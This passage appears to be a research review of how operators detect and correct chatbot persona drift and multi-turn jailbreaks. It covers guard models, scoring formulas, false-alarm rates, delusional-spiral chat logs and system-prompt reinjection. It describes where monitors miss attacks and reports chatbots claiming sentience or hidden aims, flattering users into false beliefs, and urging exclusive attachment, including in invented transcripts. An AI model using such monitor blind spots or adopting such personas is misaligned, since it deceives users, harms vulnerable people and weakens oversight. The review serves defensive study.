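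In the main tests, Tan and colleagues told HRGuard which users were the potential victims, and it left them alone. An operator would not have this information. When the researchers withheld it for two chatbots, the gate wrongly blocked 7.6 and 5.2 per cent of the victims' conversations. The results also depended on which model graded the finished conversations. HRGuard still reduced harmful help when two other models did the grading, but by the grading of a third, Llama 3.2 3B, harmful help rose from 50 to 70 per cent of all conversations when the gate checked replies.

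Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine the current turn with history differently. One prompt rates the risk of the latest message, *R*, from 1 to 5. A second reads the whole history and judges whether the conversation is heading somewhere harmful, and a third judges whether the chatbot's reply might assist that. The last two judgments from the previous turn produce a history term *H*, which is zero if both are clean. The score is

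F = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1) ÷ 4) × *H*,

so history counts fully when the latest message looks innocent and not at all when it is already at 5. If *H* were 2.4, to take an invented value, a message rated 2 would score 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8. THRD answers normally up to 2.0, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that, so the same message would get a normal answer in a clean conversation and a refusal in this one. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything that follows.

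THRD cut the success rate of two automated multi-turn attack methods from between 73 and 100 per cent to between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent on two small open-weight models. It first intervened at the second turn or later in more than 70 per cent of attacks by one of these methods. The revealing message may have arrived in the second turn, where an ordinary guard would have caught it too, so this doesn't prove that a defence needs memory, as Ma and colleagues claim. Removing the component that reads the history is a better test, and it raised attack success on one model from 1.6 to 26.1 per cent. Shuffling the history hardly mattered, raising attack success from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent on one model and from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent on the other. THRD seems to benefit mostly from having the earlier text, and much less from following how the conversation developed.

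THRD is also slow. Its checks take about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other on a single consumer graphics card, and most of that time is spent reading the history. With the two models, THRD refused 12.4 and 18.8 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, roughly three points more than the undefended models. Those prompts are single messages, so the test does not measure how often a long harmless conversation would trigger the permanent refusal. This may be a problem, because THRD adds a penalty when scores rise over three turns, and under the published formula three equal scores also count as a rise.

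### Whether an average can work

Guida and colleagues make a more basic criticism of systems like THRD. They write that averaging the risk of each turn into one number is "insufficient by construction", and cite Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) for the proof.

Corll wanted a formula that software sitting between an app and a chatbot could compute without calling another model. The obvious candidate is a weighted average of turn scores in which later turns count up to twice as much. Corll proves that if every turn scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation lasts, so an alarm with a limit of 0.7 never goes off. More generally, an average can't exceed the highest turn score.

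Averaging can still be useful, because the operator can set a lower limit for the average than for a single turn. Corll's formula gives a higher score to a conversation in which every turn is suspicious than to one with a single suspicious turn among clean ones, although Corll states that the two score the same. In a four-turn conversation, the average is 0.5 if every turn scores 0.5, but if only one turn does and the rest are clean, it lies between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on where that turn falls. A limit of 0.4 would separate the two cases.

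The more serious weakness is dilution. If a chatbot behaves normally for 95 turns and then scores 0.5 on each of the next five, the weighted average is about 0.03, so such a system would barely detect a persona that changes late in a long conversation. Averaging only the last five turns would solve that particular problem.

The proof also doesn't apply to sums. In the hand calculation above, the running total passed 6 with turn scores of only 3. THRD adds a history term to the current score, and HRGuard adds scores up, so neither has the ceiling that Corll describes. Guida and colleagues nonetheless count THRD among the systems that average their scores.

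Corll's replacement starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that matched a suspicious pattern, with further bonuses for variety, escalation and repetition. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95 and trigger the alarm. Forty such turns would get the same score because the share of matching turns is an average. On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of harmless conversations. However, Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in a collection of known adversarial prompts. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the users' wording was innocuous. Persona drift also tends to happen in ordinary language, so a list of suspicious phrases would probably be bad at detecting it.

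Guida and colleagues compared their Cognitive Firewall with their own version of THRD. The firewall prompts an 8-billion-parameter model with up to four separate questions per turn, including whether the transcript shows escalation, and blocks if any answer indicates danger. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded 14 per cent of the time against the firewall and 40 per cent against their version of THRD. But that version left out the component that evaluates replies, and when Ma and colleagues removed that component from the original THRD, attack success rose from 1.6 to 17.1 per cent. Guida and colleagues also developed their prompts on conversations from the same test sets. The comparison is therefore too uneven to show whether separate verdicts are better than one combined score.

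*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It compares the full detector with a version that averages the numerical representations of all the turns and applies a linear classifier, which is mathematically the same as giving each turn a learned score and averaging the scores. The averaging version still caught 75.6 per cent of jailbreaks, but the full detector caught 92.1 per cent and raised fewer false alarms (2.8 against 4.6 per cent), so averaging loses useful information.

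### Giving a guard model the full transcript

Giving a guard model the whole transcript to classify works to some extent. The escalation check in the Cognitive Firewall is a general-purpose model prompted for the task, and it was the first check to fire in 48 of 50 gradually escalating conversations. Removing it reduced the share of contained attacks by 14 to 28 percentage points on the three multi-turn test sets.

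Guard models miss more unsafe content as transcripts get longer, because developers have trained most of them on short texts. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short safe or unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guards on the results. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe passages the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Llama Guard 4 fell from 56 to 7 per cent, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the most robust guard, fell from 84 to 69. Accuracy on the safe passages barely changed on average, so the guards mostly shifted towards labelling everything safe rather than becoming erratic.

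To find out whether length itself was to blame, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell by only 18 points, compared with 51 when the filler was harmless. The main cause was therefore dilution. In six guards that the researchers examined internally, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one.)

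The dilution result suggests that a full-transcript guard would tend to detect a persona change late, though nobody has tested this with personas. In the first few turns after the change, when intervention would be most useful, the evidence is a small part of a long and mostly normal text. Once a chatbot has spent forty turns as a mystical oracle, the evidence is everywhere in the transcript, which resembles the easier, repeated condition.

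Chen and colleagues improved detection by splitting the text into chunks and checking each one, with chunk settings based on the text's length. This raised performance by an average of 22 per cent across six guards and five benchmarks. The method suits cases where one passage contains all the evidence. If the evidence is a difference between turn 3 and turn 60, chunking brings back the original problem, because no chunk contains both turns.

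### Encoding turns, then the conversation

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that processes a conversation in two stages instead of running one model over the whole transcript. First, a small language model turns each message into a summary vector, a list of 768 numbers, along with separate vectors for its individual tokens. A second network then compares the summaries, using labels for their order and speaker, and can look back at the tokens of any message that needs a closer look. It outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

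A standard language model compares every token in a text with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, reading them all together takes about 38 million comparisons per layer, while reading them separately takes about 1.6 million. The second network adds relatively little work because it starts from only 24 summaries.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8 per cent of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, caught 78.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B, which received only the last few messages, caught 36.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favoured the detector, since its training data covered many of the attack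 types in the test, including synthetic ones. The training data also included harmless conversations that grow longer and more complex in the way attacks do, which probably helped limit false alarms.

Several of its settings would have to change for persona monitoring. It keeps only the most recent 24 messages, or 12 turns, and cuts each one at 256 tokens, about 190 words. By the end of a 60-turn conversation, it would have none of the original assistant persona left to compare with the current one. It also drops the chatbot's final reply before giving a verdict, because it judges whether the user's latest message continues an attack, but that reply may be the best available evidence that the persona has changed.

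### Reasoning about the trajectory before replying

The fourth design puts the assessment inside the chatbot. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short four-step analysis of the conversation before each reply.

The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a fixed set of 11 cues. Four concern social pressure: emotional pressure, rapport-building, claims of authority and academic pretexts. Three concern the structure of the conversation: gradual escalation, splitting a task into parts, and approaching a forbidden subject through a related innocent one. The other four are hypothetical framing, presenting a harmful request as routine, exploiting earlier refusals, and disguising the wording. Next the model writes the strongest argument that the user means well and the strongest argument that the user does not, and rates how plausible each is from 1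 to 10. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means answering normally, 3 means answering within limits, and 4 or 5 means declining.

Miah and colleagues included the two readings to stop the model from settling on an interpretation too early. A question about poisons, for instance, is more suspicious after ten turns about a hated neighbour than after ten turns about a detective novel. When both readings are written out, a strong innocent explanation can outweigh a moderately suspicious one.

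The training data consisted of 4,000 multi-turn attacks from five automated methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an example analysis for each point in each conversation. Miah and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 12,500 of these examples. They then used reinforcement learning on another 5,700, rewarding accurate risk scores, correct cues and, most heavily, replies that matched the right action. They penalized underestimating the risk by one point twice as heavily as overestimating it by one point.

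They tested the result on 120 harmful aims kept out of training, using seven attack methods. They measured over-refusal with two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Average attack success | Full compliance with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted for several turns | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Repeated safety reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, a model trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
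| TRACE, imitation stage only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE was the only defence that sharply cut attack success without making the model refuse more harmless prompts. The reminder stopped more attacks than the guard model, but it made the chatbot refuse far more requests that sounded sensitive. STAIR, the strongest rival, increased these refusals even more. The TRACE recipe also worked on Qwen3 8B, cutting average attack success from 77.0 to 13.8 per cent.

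However, five of the seven attack methods had also supplied training data. On the other two, TRACE still came first, but its lead over STAIR shrank to about 4 points on one (20.0 against 24.2 per cent) and less than 1 on the other (19.2 against 20.0). Its large average lead comes from the kinds of attack it was trained on. On new kinds, its main benefit is that it matches or slightly beats STAIR without refusing nearly half of the harmless prompts.

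The analysis did respond to how the conversation developed. During attacks, TRACE reported at least one cue in 4 per cent of first turns and 85 per cent of seventh turns, while the rate stayed near zero in harmless multi-turn conversations. TRACE wrote an average of 251 tokens of analysis per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks. STAIR averaged 594 in ordinary conversations and 660 during attacks. The user has to wait for these tokens before the reply begins, though Miah and colleagues don't give the delay in seconds.

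TRACE would need different cues and training examples to detect a changed persona, because its present cues describe what the user is doing. A lonely person who writes warmly and mentions being upset could match the cues for rapport-building and emotional pressure without attempting an attack, while no cue covers a chatbot that starts to claim hidden aims. Unlike a separate classifier, the model that assesses the conversation is also the one whose character may have changed, and it has the same transcript in its context. An entrenched persona might therefore influence the analysis as well as the reply. Jailbreak tests can't rule this out, because they measure whether the model gives harmful help, not whether it can recognise a change in its own character.

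### False alarms in long conversations

A classifier that runs after every turn has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it mistakenly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless turns. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 turns has a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, chance of producing no false alarms, so about 39 per cent of such conversations produce at least one. To keep that figure at 1 per cent, the classifier would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless turns.

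In practice, the errors would not be independent. The classifier might repeatedly flag a novelist's dialogue with a fictional cult leader by mistake, but never a conversation about spreadsheets. This clustering lowers the share of conversations with a false alarm, but the same users would get false alarms repeatedly. Errors in trajectory scores are especially prone to clustering because each score uses most of the same text as the one before.

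Because real cases are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 goes bad, and a classifier has 90 per cent sensitivity (it catches 90 per cent of bad conversations) and 99 per cent specificity (it clears 99 per cent of harmless ones). Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are bad, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8 per cent.

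Published results can understate how many alarms would be false in real use, because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic is likely to. In a test by Hu and colleagues, 95.9 per cent of their detector's alarms were correct, but 42 per cent of the test conversations were jailbreaks. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were jailbreaks, only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

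Catching more of the bad conversations would barely help, since even with perfect sensitivity only 9 per cent of the example classifier's alarms would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99.9 per cent instead would bring that to 47 per cent. How common persona entrenchment is in real use remains unknown, so the true rate may differ from the 1 in 1,000 assumed here. But if it is anywhere near that rare, about eleven in twelve of the original classifier's alarms would be false. That would make THRD's permanent refusal hard to justify, and only responses that do little harm when the alarm is wrong would be suitable.

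## Detecting a changed persona when no request is harmful

A jailbreak detector would not flag a user for telling a chatbot about a lonely week. But thirty turns in, the chatbot might reply that its developers make it hide its feelings and that it understands the user better than any friend could. The problem is then entirely in the chatbot's replies. Lu and colleagues saw models drift without any jailbreak in conversations like this one, among others. To catch such a change, a detector has to judge what the chatbot writes about itself and its relationship with the user, without flagging users who are writing fiction or discussing philosophy.

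### Signals in the text

The most direct signal is a chatbot claiming that it is sentient, that it conceals its aims, or that it did something it has no means of doing. Milder human-like behaviours are less useful. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tracked 14 such behaviours and found that most first appeared only after several turns, which is a reason to read the whole conversation. But all the models they tested behaved similarly, mainly by showing empathy, validating the user and writing in the first person, so an alarm triggered by warmth would have flagged every model.

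A change of voice is easy to measure, for example by comparing the vocabulary and formality of recent replies with those of the first few. In the coding sessions of *ContextEcho*, drift appeared mostly in behaviour that depends on identity or register, so voice is worth monitoring. But a change of voice alone is weak evidence of a changed persona, because a chatbot's voice also changes when a user asks for a limerick.

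Agreement that rises over time is a third signal, and a simulation shows why it matters and how a detector could miss it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the chatbot has a fixed probability of choosing the response that best supports the user's stated opinion; otherwise, it reports a fact at random. When it always chose the supportive response, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent certain of the false claim. Even when it did so in only one round in ten, more users became that certain than with an impartial chatbot.

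Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements made false certainty in the user rarer but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Checking each reply for accuracy would miss this selection. Watching only for a rise in agreement would also be insufficient, since the chatbot's tendency to agree stayed constant while the user's confidence grew. A detector needs to measure the level of agreement as well as the trend. However, the simulation contains no real conversations, and a user who is usually right will also get a lot of agreement.

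The last signal is contradiction of an earlier self-description. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated characters in dialogue, measured something similar by asking each character the same questions before and during a conversation. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the drift at time *t* was

drift(*t*) = cosine distance between answer(*t*) and answer(0),

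which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. An operator could ask a chatbot at the start whether it has aims that it hides from its developers, then ask again at turn 40 on a copy of the session, so that the user never sees the question. The distance alone might be too crude for this purpose, because "I have hidden aims" and "I have no hidden aims" share most of their words and their subject. A language model that compares the two answers would probably notice the reversal more reliably.

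### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied these signals in real conversations. They collected logs from 19 people, many of them reached through a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages per conversation and a maximum of 5,067. Eighty-one per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

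After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, each defining something a user or chatbot might do in a message and giving examples. Three of the codes closely match the personas at issue here, but none of the 28 covers concealed aims. Averaged across participants, the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent of its messages, used metaphysical themes such as awakening and spirals in 41.7 per cent, and claimed a connection with the user that others lacked in 7.7 per cent.

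Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labelled every message after reading it together with the three messages before it. To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 messages by hand, 20 for each code. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9 per cent of them. Two raters who assigned labels at random, but as often as the model and the humans did, would have agreed on about 49 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving the share of the possible improvement over chance:

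κ = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57.

The human raters scored 0.61 among themselves on a related measure, so the model was nearly as consistent with them as they were with one another. But reliability varied greatly between codes. The model matched the humans on 19 of 20 messages for claims of sentience and on 16 of 20 for claims of a unique connection. For expressions of friendship, its kappa was 0.03, barely better than chance, and the humans hardly agreed with each other either. These figures are rough, with only 20 messages per code, but they suggest that a detector should rely on explicit claims and give little weight to friendliness.

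The model also produced many false alarms. In the half of the sample that the researchers had drawn at random, it applied the code to 49 messages, and the humans confirmed only 19. These logs were full of the behaviour the code describes, so the share of false alarms would be even larger in ordinary traffic. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only to compute broad statistics or to select messages for human review.

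Romantic messages and claims of sentience were associated with longer conversations. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation. Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, were followed by more than twice as many messages as those that didn't, and the chatbot's claims of sentience were followed by over 50 per cent more messages than when it made no such claim. The claims may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have produced the claims. Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but so would users who enjoy both romance and long chats.

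In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to imply sentience. The baseline was the average rate across all the logs, including any practical chats, so part of the difference reflects the type of conversation rather than a reaction to what the user had just written.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots for just as long without coming to harm. A detector's designer can therefore learn from the logs which themes occur when things go badly, but not how often the same themes occur when nothing is wrong. The researchers state that their inventory is not meant to classify conversations as delusional.

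### Comparing messages with reference sentences

Labelling every message with a large model is expensive. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a cheaper tool for coding assistants that needs no access to the model's weights and makes no call to a language model to compute its score. It compares each user prompt with 25 sentences describing good working habits and 35 describing mistakes, such as assuming that a program works without testing it. An embedding model supplies the similarities. The score is

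drift = mean similarity to the three closest good habits − mean similarity to the three closest mistakes,

with optional weights for individual sentences. If a prompt has a mean similarity of 0.48 to the good habits and 0.52 to the mistakes, its score is −0.04. This is below the limit of −0.032, so the tool inserts a warning into the coding assistant's context. A single very close match with a mistake also triggers the warning.

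Wang tested the tool on 100 invented prompts, half of them examples of bad practice, and reported an AUC of 0.92. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the best cutoff, the tool classified 84 of the prompts correctly. These figures are too favourable, because Wang had reworded ten prompts that an earlier version misclassified and added them to the list of mistakes. Before that change, the AUC was 0.84 and the accuracy 77 per cent. Wang also reports in the abstract an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions not used in the tuning, but the evaluation section lists those results as still to come.

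Wang's phrasing of the reference sentences mattered more than the choice of embedding model. General maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" performed no better than guessing. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of concrete actions raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79. In Wang's own sessions, about 80 per cent of the false alarms came from automatic notifications that the software passed along as if the user had typed them, and a simple filter removed these.

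The tool measures whether a user's prompt resembles a known kind of mistake, although the paper's subtitle refers to persona drift detection. It doesn't analyze the chatbot's replies, so it can't detect a chatbot that claims to be sentient in answer to an innocent question. A developer could adapt the method by comparing replies with sentences such as "I hide my plans from the people who made me", but nobody appears to have tested this.

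### Three invented transcripts

Three made-up conversations show where these methods would probably succeed or fail.

In the villain game, a user asks the chatbot to play a ship's computer that plots against its crew. By the twelfth turn, the computer boasts that nobody suspects where it is really steering the ship. The user then steps out of the story to ask whether the plot is too dark for a 12-year-old's birthday party. The chatbot answers in its usual voice and suggests a gentler ending.

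The consciousness talk is a calm discussion of whether language models could have experiences. The chatbot writes, "Do I feel anything? I can't settle that by examining my own words, since I learned them from people who do." It had expressed the same uncertainty in its first reply.

The broken game starts with the same ship's computer. At turn 25, the user stops the story and asks whether the chatbot is really hiding anything from its developers. The chatbot replies that the game was the only safe way to tell the truth. When the user mentions dinner with a sister, it warns that she will never understand the user the way it does.

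| Signal | Villain game | Consciousness talk | Broken game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims feelings or hidden aims | Yes, in character | Raises the question of feelings | Yes, as itself |
| Changes its voice | Yes, on request | Hardly | Yes |
| Contradicts its first self-description | Only within the story | No | Yes |
| Keeps the persona after the user leaves the story | No | No story to leave | Yes |

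Moore and colleagues' sentience code would probably match all three. It includes questions that imply the chatbot might have feelings, so the line "Do I feel anything?" qualifies. Their code for delusional statements by the chatbot excludes fiction, so it would be better at separating the villain game from the broken one. But the labelling model agreed with humans on only 15 of 20 messages for that code. The model was also given only three earlier messages, so by the twelfth turn its input would no longer include the agreement to play a game.

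*Nautilus Compass* would probably not flag any of the three conversations, because every user prompt is reasonable and none is about coding. A version that compared replies with sentences about hidden plans would flag both games, because similarity in meaning doesn't show whether a character is speaking.

The bottom row of the table distinguishes the villain game from the broken one, but it depends on someone stepping outside the story. If the user never does, the operator has to ask an out-of-story question in a copy of the session. The conversation about consciousness could also be less clear-cut than in this example, since a chatbot might contradict its first reply because a good argument changed its mind. Giving reasons and remaining uncertain would count in its favour, while asking for secrecy or disparaging the user's friends would not.

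A user can lose track of the fiction even when the chatbot can still step out of its role. One person in Moore and colleagues' study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. A detector that checks only the chatbot would miss this, so it also has to look for signs that the user has stopped treating the role as fiction.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

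The operator can replace the suspicious reply before the user sees it, which also keeps it out of the context. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it automatically blocks replies its classifiers identify as violating its models' safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. When a block failed, the classifier had usually underestimated how serious the content was. Replacing one reply leaves the earlier ones in place, so the persona may return at the next turn.

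Inserting a correction is a lighter response. The best direct evidence on inserted alerts comes from Wang, who gave six commercial models 20 prompts that invited bad practice, with and without the tool's warning. A seventh model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the warning, the average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that could be chance. The warning did make the models less likely to go along with invented past agreements (an improvement of 0.071), but their scores for refusing destructive actions fell slightly, though this could also be chance. Wang suspects that quoting the destructive action in the warning drew the models' attention to it. A correction that repeats a chatbot's claim to be sentient might also draw attention to that claim.

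Another option is to pass the conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. This would happen whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI was sending such conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025).

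A new model has its own training but still reads the old transcript, including every reply in the changed persona. Anthropic tests a similar situation by giving Claude real conversations about mental health struggles that have already become concerning, to see whether it can correct course. In separate multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56 per cent for the older Opus 4.1, so the choice of model can make a large difference, at least for conversations about those risks.

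The published measurement closest to the exclusive-companion persona is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to emotional reliance, which includes exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of replies graded automatically as meeting OpenAI's guidelines rose from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the guidelines became about 80 per cent less common in real traffic. Clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o rather than the previous GPT-5 and found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesired answers. They agreed on what counted as undesired only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

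These figures measure retraining, so they don't show what routing adds. OpenAI also reported over 95 per cent reliability in difficult long conversations, where it had acknowledged a weakness that August. However, its example concerned requests for self-harm instructions. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 16 per cent for harm to others. It did not publish the starting rates, and the work covered only those acute risks, which do not include a chatbot calmly claiming to have secret goals.

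Suggesting a break barely inconveniences the user and may help someone who has been talking all night. But it leaves the context unchanged, and OpenAI has not published measurements of how its break reminders affect drift.

Ending the conversation is the most drastic response. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this ability, which the company developed mainly out of concern for its models' possible welfare. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive user have failed. Anthropic tells it not to when someone may be at imminent risk. A conversation between an affectionate user and a possessive chatbot would rarely meet these conditions, and the model whose persona had changed would have to make the decision.

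Even then the persona could survive. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue with most of the transcript intact. One participant studied by Moore and colleagues had the chatbot write a ritual description of its own personality, then pasted it into several new conversations to bring that personality back.

### Surveillance, interrupted stories and sudden loss

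A system that reads every intimate conversation for signs of attachment is a form of surveillance, even if no person sees the text. The privacy concern is greater when an alarm can have consequences outside the chat. When users plan to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversations to human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. In 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI allows users to appeal and says it may contact other people in some sensitive cases.

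Persona monitoring can be much less intrusive. Its purpose is to correct the chatbot, so the operator could analyse the text automatically, keep only a score and intervene only by changing the chatbot's replies. Some intrusion would remain, because the user's messages help to show whether both sides still regard a story as fiction. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and speak to users directly. That might help someone in danger, but it would be hard to justify if the monitor had detected only a change in tone.

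Writers and players object that a safety notice in the middle of a scene spoils it, and that adults are entitled to dark fiction. The villain game supports them, because the chatbot behaved properly throughout. An operator can answer most of this objection by testing a copy of the conversation first and interrupting only if the persona persists outside the story. Moore and colleagues propose a stricter policy. They would stop general-purpose chatbots from expressing any romantic or platonic interest in users, despite its possible value for fiction, because such messages seemed to draw people into delusion in the logs they studied. That would also prevent a good deal of harmless role-play, but their sample can't show how much because it included no users whose use was harmless.

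Someone attached to a persona can experience its sudden disappearance as a loss. The complaints about GPT-4o routing showed that users notice and resent a change of model. Many people in the Moore study feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and these fears seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, and an abrupt switch could seem to confirm such a belief.

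Leaving the persona in place is also risky, since it may be sustaining the belief. A gentler correction would keep the facts of the conversation, such as the sister's name and the plans for dinner, but drop the claims of sentience and exclusivity. It would also tell the user that the replies had changed and why. OpenAI's per-message routing preserves the conversation, but ChatGPT named the new model only when the user asked.

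## Repeating the system prompt during a conversation

A gentle way to correct a chatbot is reinjection, which means inserting the system prompt, or a reminder of it, later in the conversation. The user needn't see the inserted text. In experiments, reinjection slows persona erosion, the fading of an assigned role. It is less clear whether it can dislodge a persona built up during the conversation, because the main studies tested whether models keep following their instructions, not whether they give up a persona.

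### Attention decay

When a language model computes the next token, units called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens. Each head's weights add up to 1, so the system prompt probably gets a smaller share as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this attention decay in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* and suggested that it makes chatbots stop following their instructions.

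The researchers first measured how quickly adherence to the system prompt declines. Two copies of Llama 2 70B chatted for eight rounds, where a round is one message from either side. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At every round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, for instance one that detected its language. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, adherence fell significantly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5's adherence fell less, by about 10 per cent.

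The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions, although it had seen only its partner's messages. A user who always writes in a mystical voice might draw a chatbot towards that voice in the same way.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention weight on the system prompt in one head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The prompt's share of the weight stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen a little with every token, so that a 1,000-token prompt would get half the weight in a context of 2,000 tokens and a quarter in one of 4,000. The difference suggests that the other speaker's text matters more than length alone. They also proved, for a much simplified model, that the tokens a model generates stay close to the prompt's tokens in activation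 space, while a user's tokens can point in new directions. They call the causal link between attention and adherence a hypothesis, because they observed only that the two fall together.

They then compared ways of strengthening the system prompt. One was to repeat it before user messages, with a chosen probability. Another, called split-softmax, changes the attention weights directly. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, split-softmax raises it to

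π′ = πᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1,

and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent.

Repetition and split-softmax both improved adherence, and both lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax matched or beat repetition overall, but repetition did better late in the conversation. Split-softmax uses no extra context, but it requires control over the model's internals.

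A later study, *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the hypothesis. It computed attention separately for the instruction and for the rest of the text, then mixed the results 60 to 40. In 50-turn conversations, this raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 32 to 81 per cent. It lowered the older Gemma 7B's compliance from 57.5 to 39 per cent, mainly because the model started giving non-answers. Weak attention to the instruction may well be part of the problem, but forcing a model to attend to it more can also make its answers worse.

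### Competing with the model's earlier replies

In the same study, Robinette and colleagues used 28 instructions that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word, and conversations of up to 50 turns. They edited the assistant's earlier replies so that all of them followed the instruction or all of them broke it. In four open-weight models, these edits affected compliance more than whether the instruction appeared never, once or at every turn. Attention decay alone doesn't explain this. The two smaller models often followed an unstated instruction simply because the earlier replies did. Compliance was highest when the instruction appeared at every turn and the earlier replies followed it.

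For an entrenched persona, this means that a reminder has to compete with every reply already written in the new character. A recovery test by Robinette and colleagues gives some idea of how well a reminder might work. They put one disobedient reply into an otherwise obedient conversation, five turns before the end, and repeated the instruction whenever they detected a failure. In 50-turn conversations with Gemma 2 27B, the repetition raised compliance from 32 to 76 per cent, while rewriting the disobedient reply and leaving the instruction at the start raised it only to 40 per cent.

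The gain came mostly from rules about style, where compliance went from 1.5 to 88 per cent. For rules about security and forbidden words it went from 58 to 67 per cent, and Gemma 7B barely improved. The test is also much easier than countering an entrenched persona would be, because the conversation contains one bad reply instead of dozens. The researchers put the instructions in user messages and did not test system prompts.

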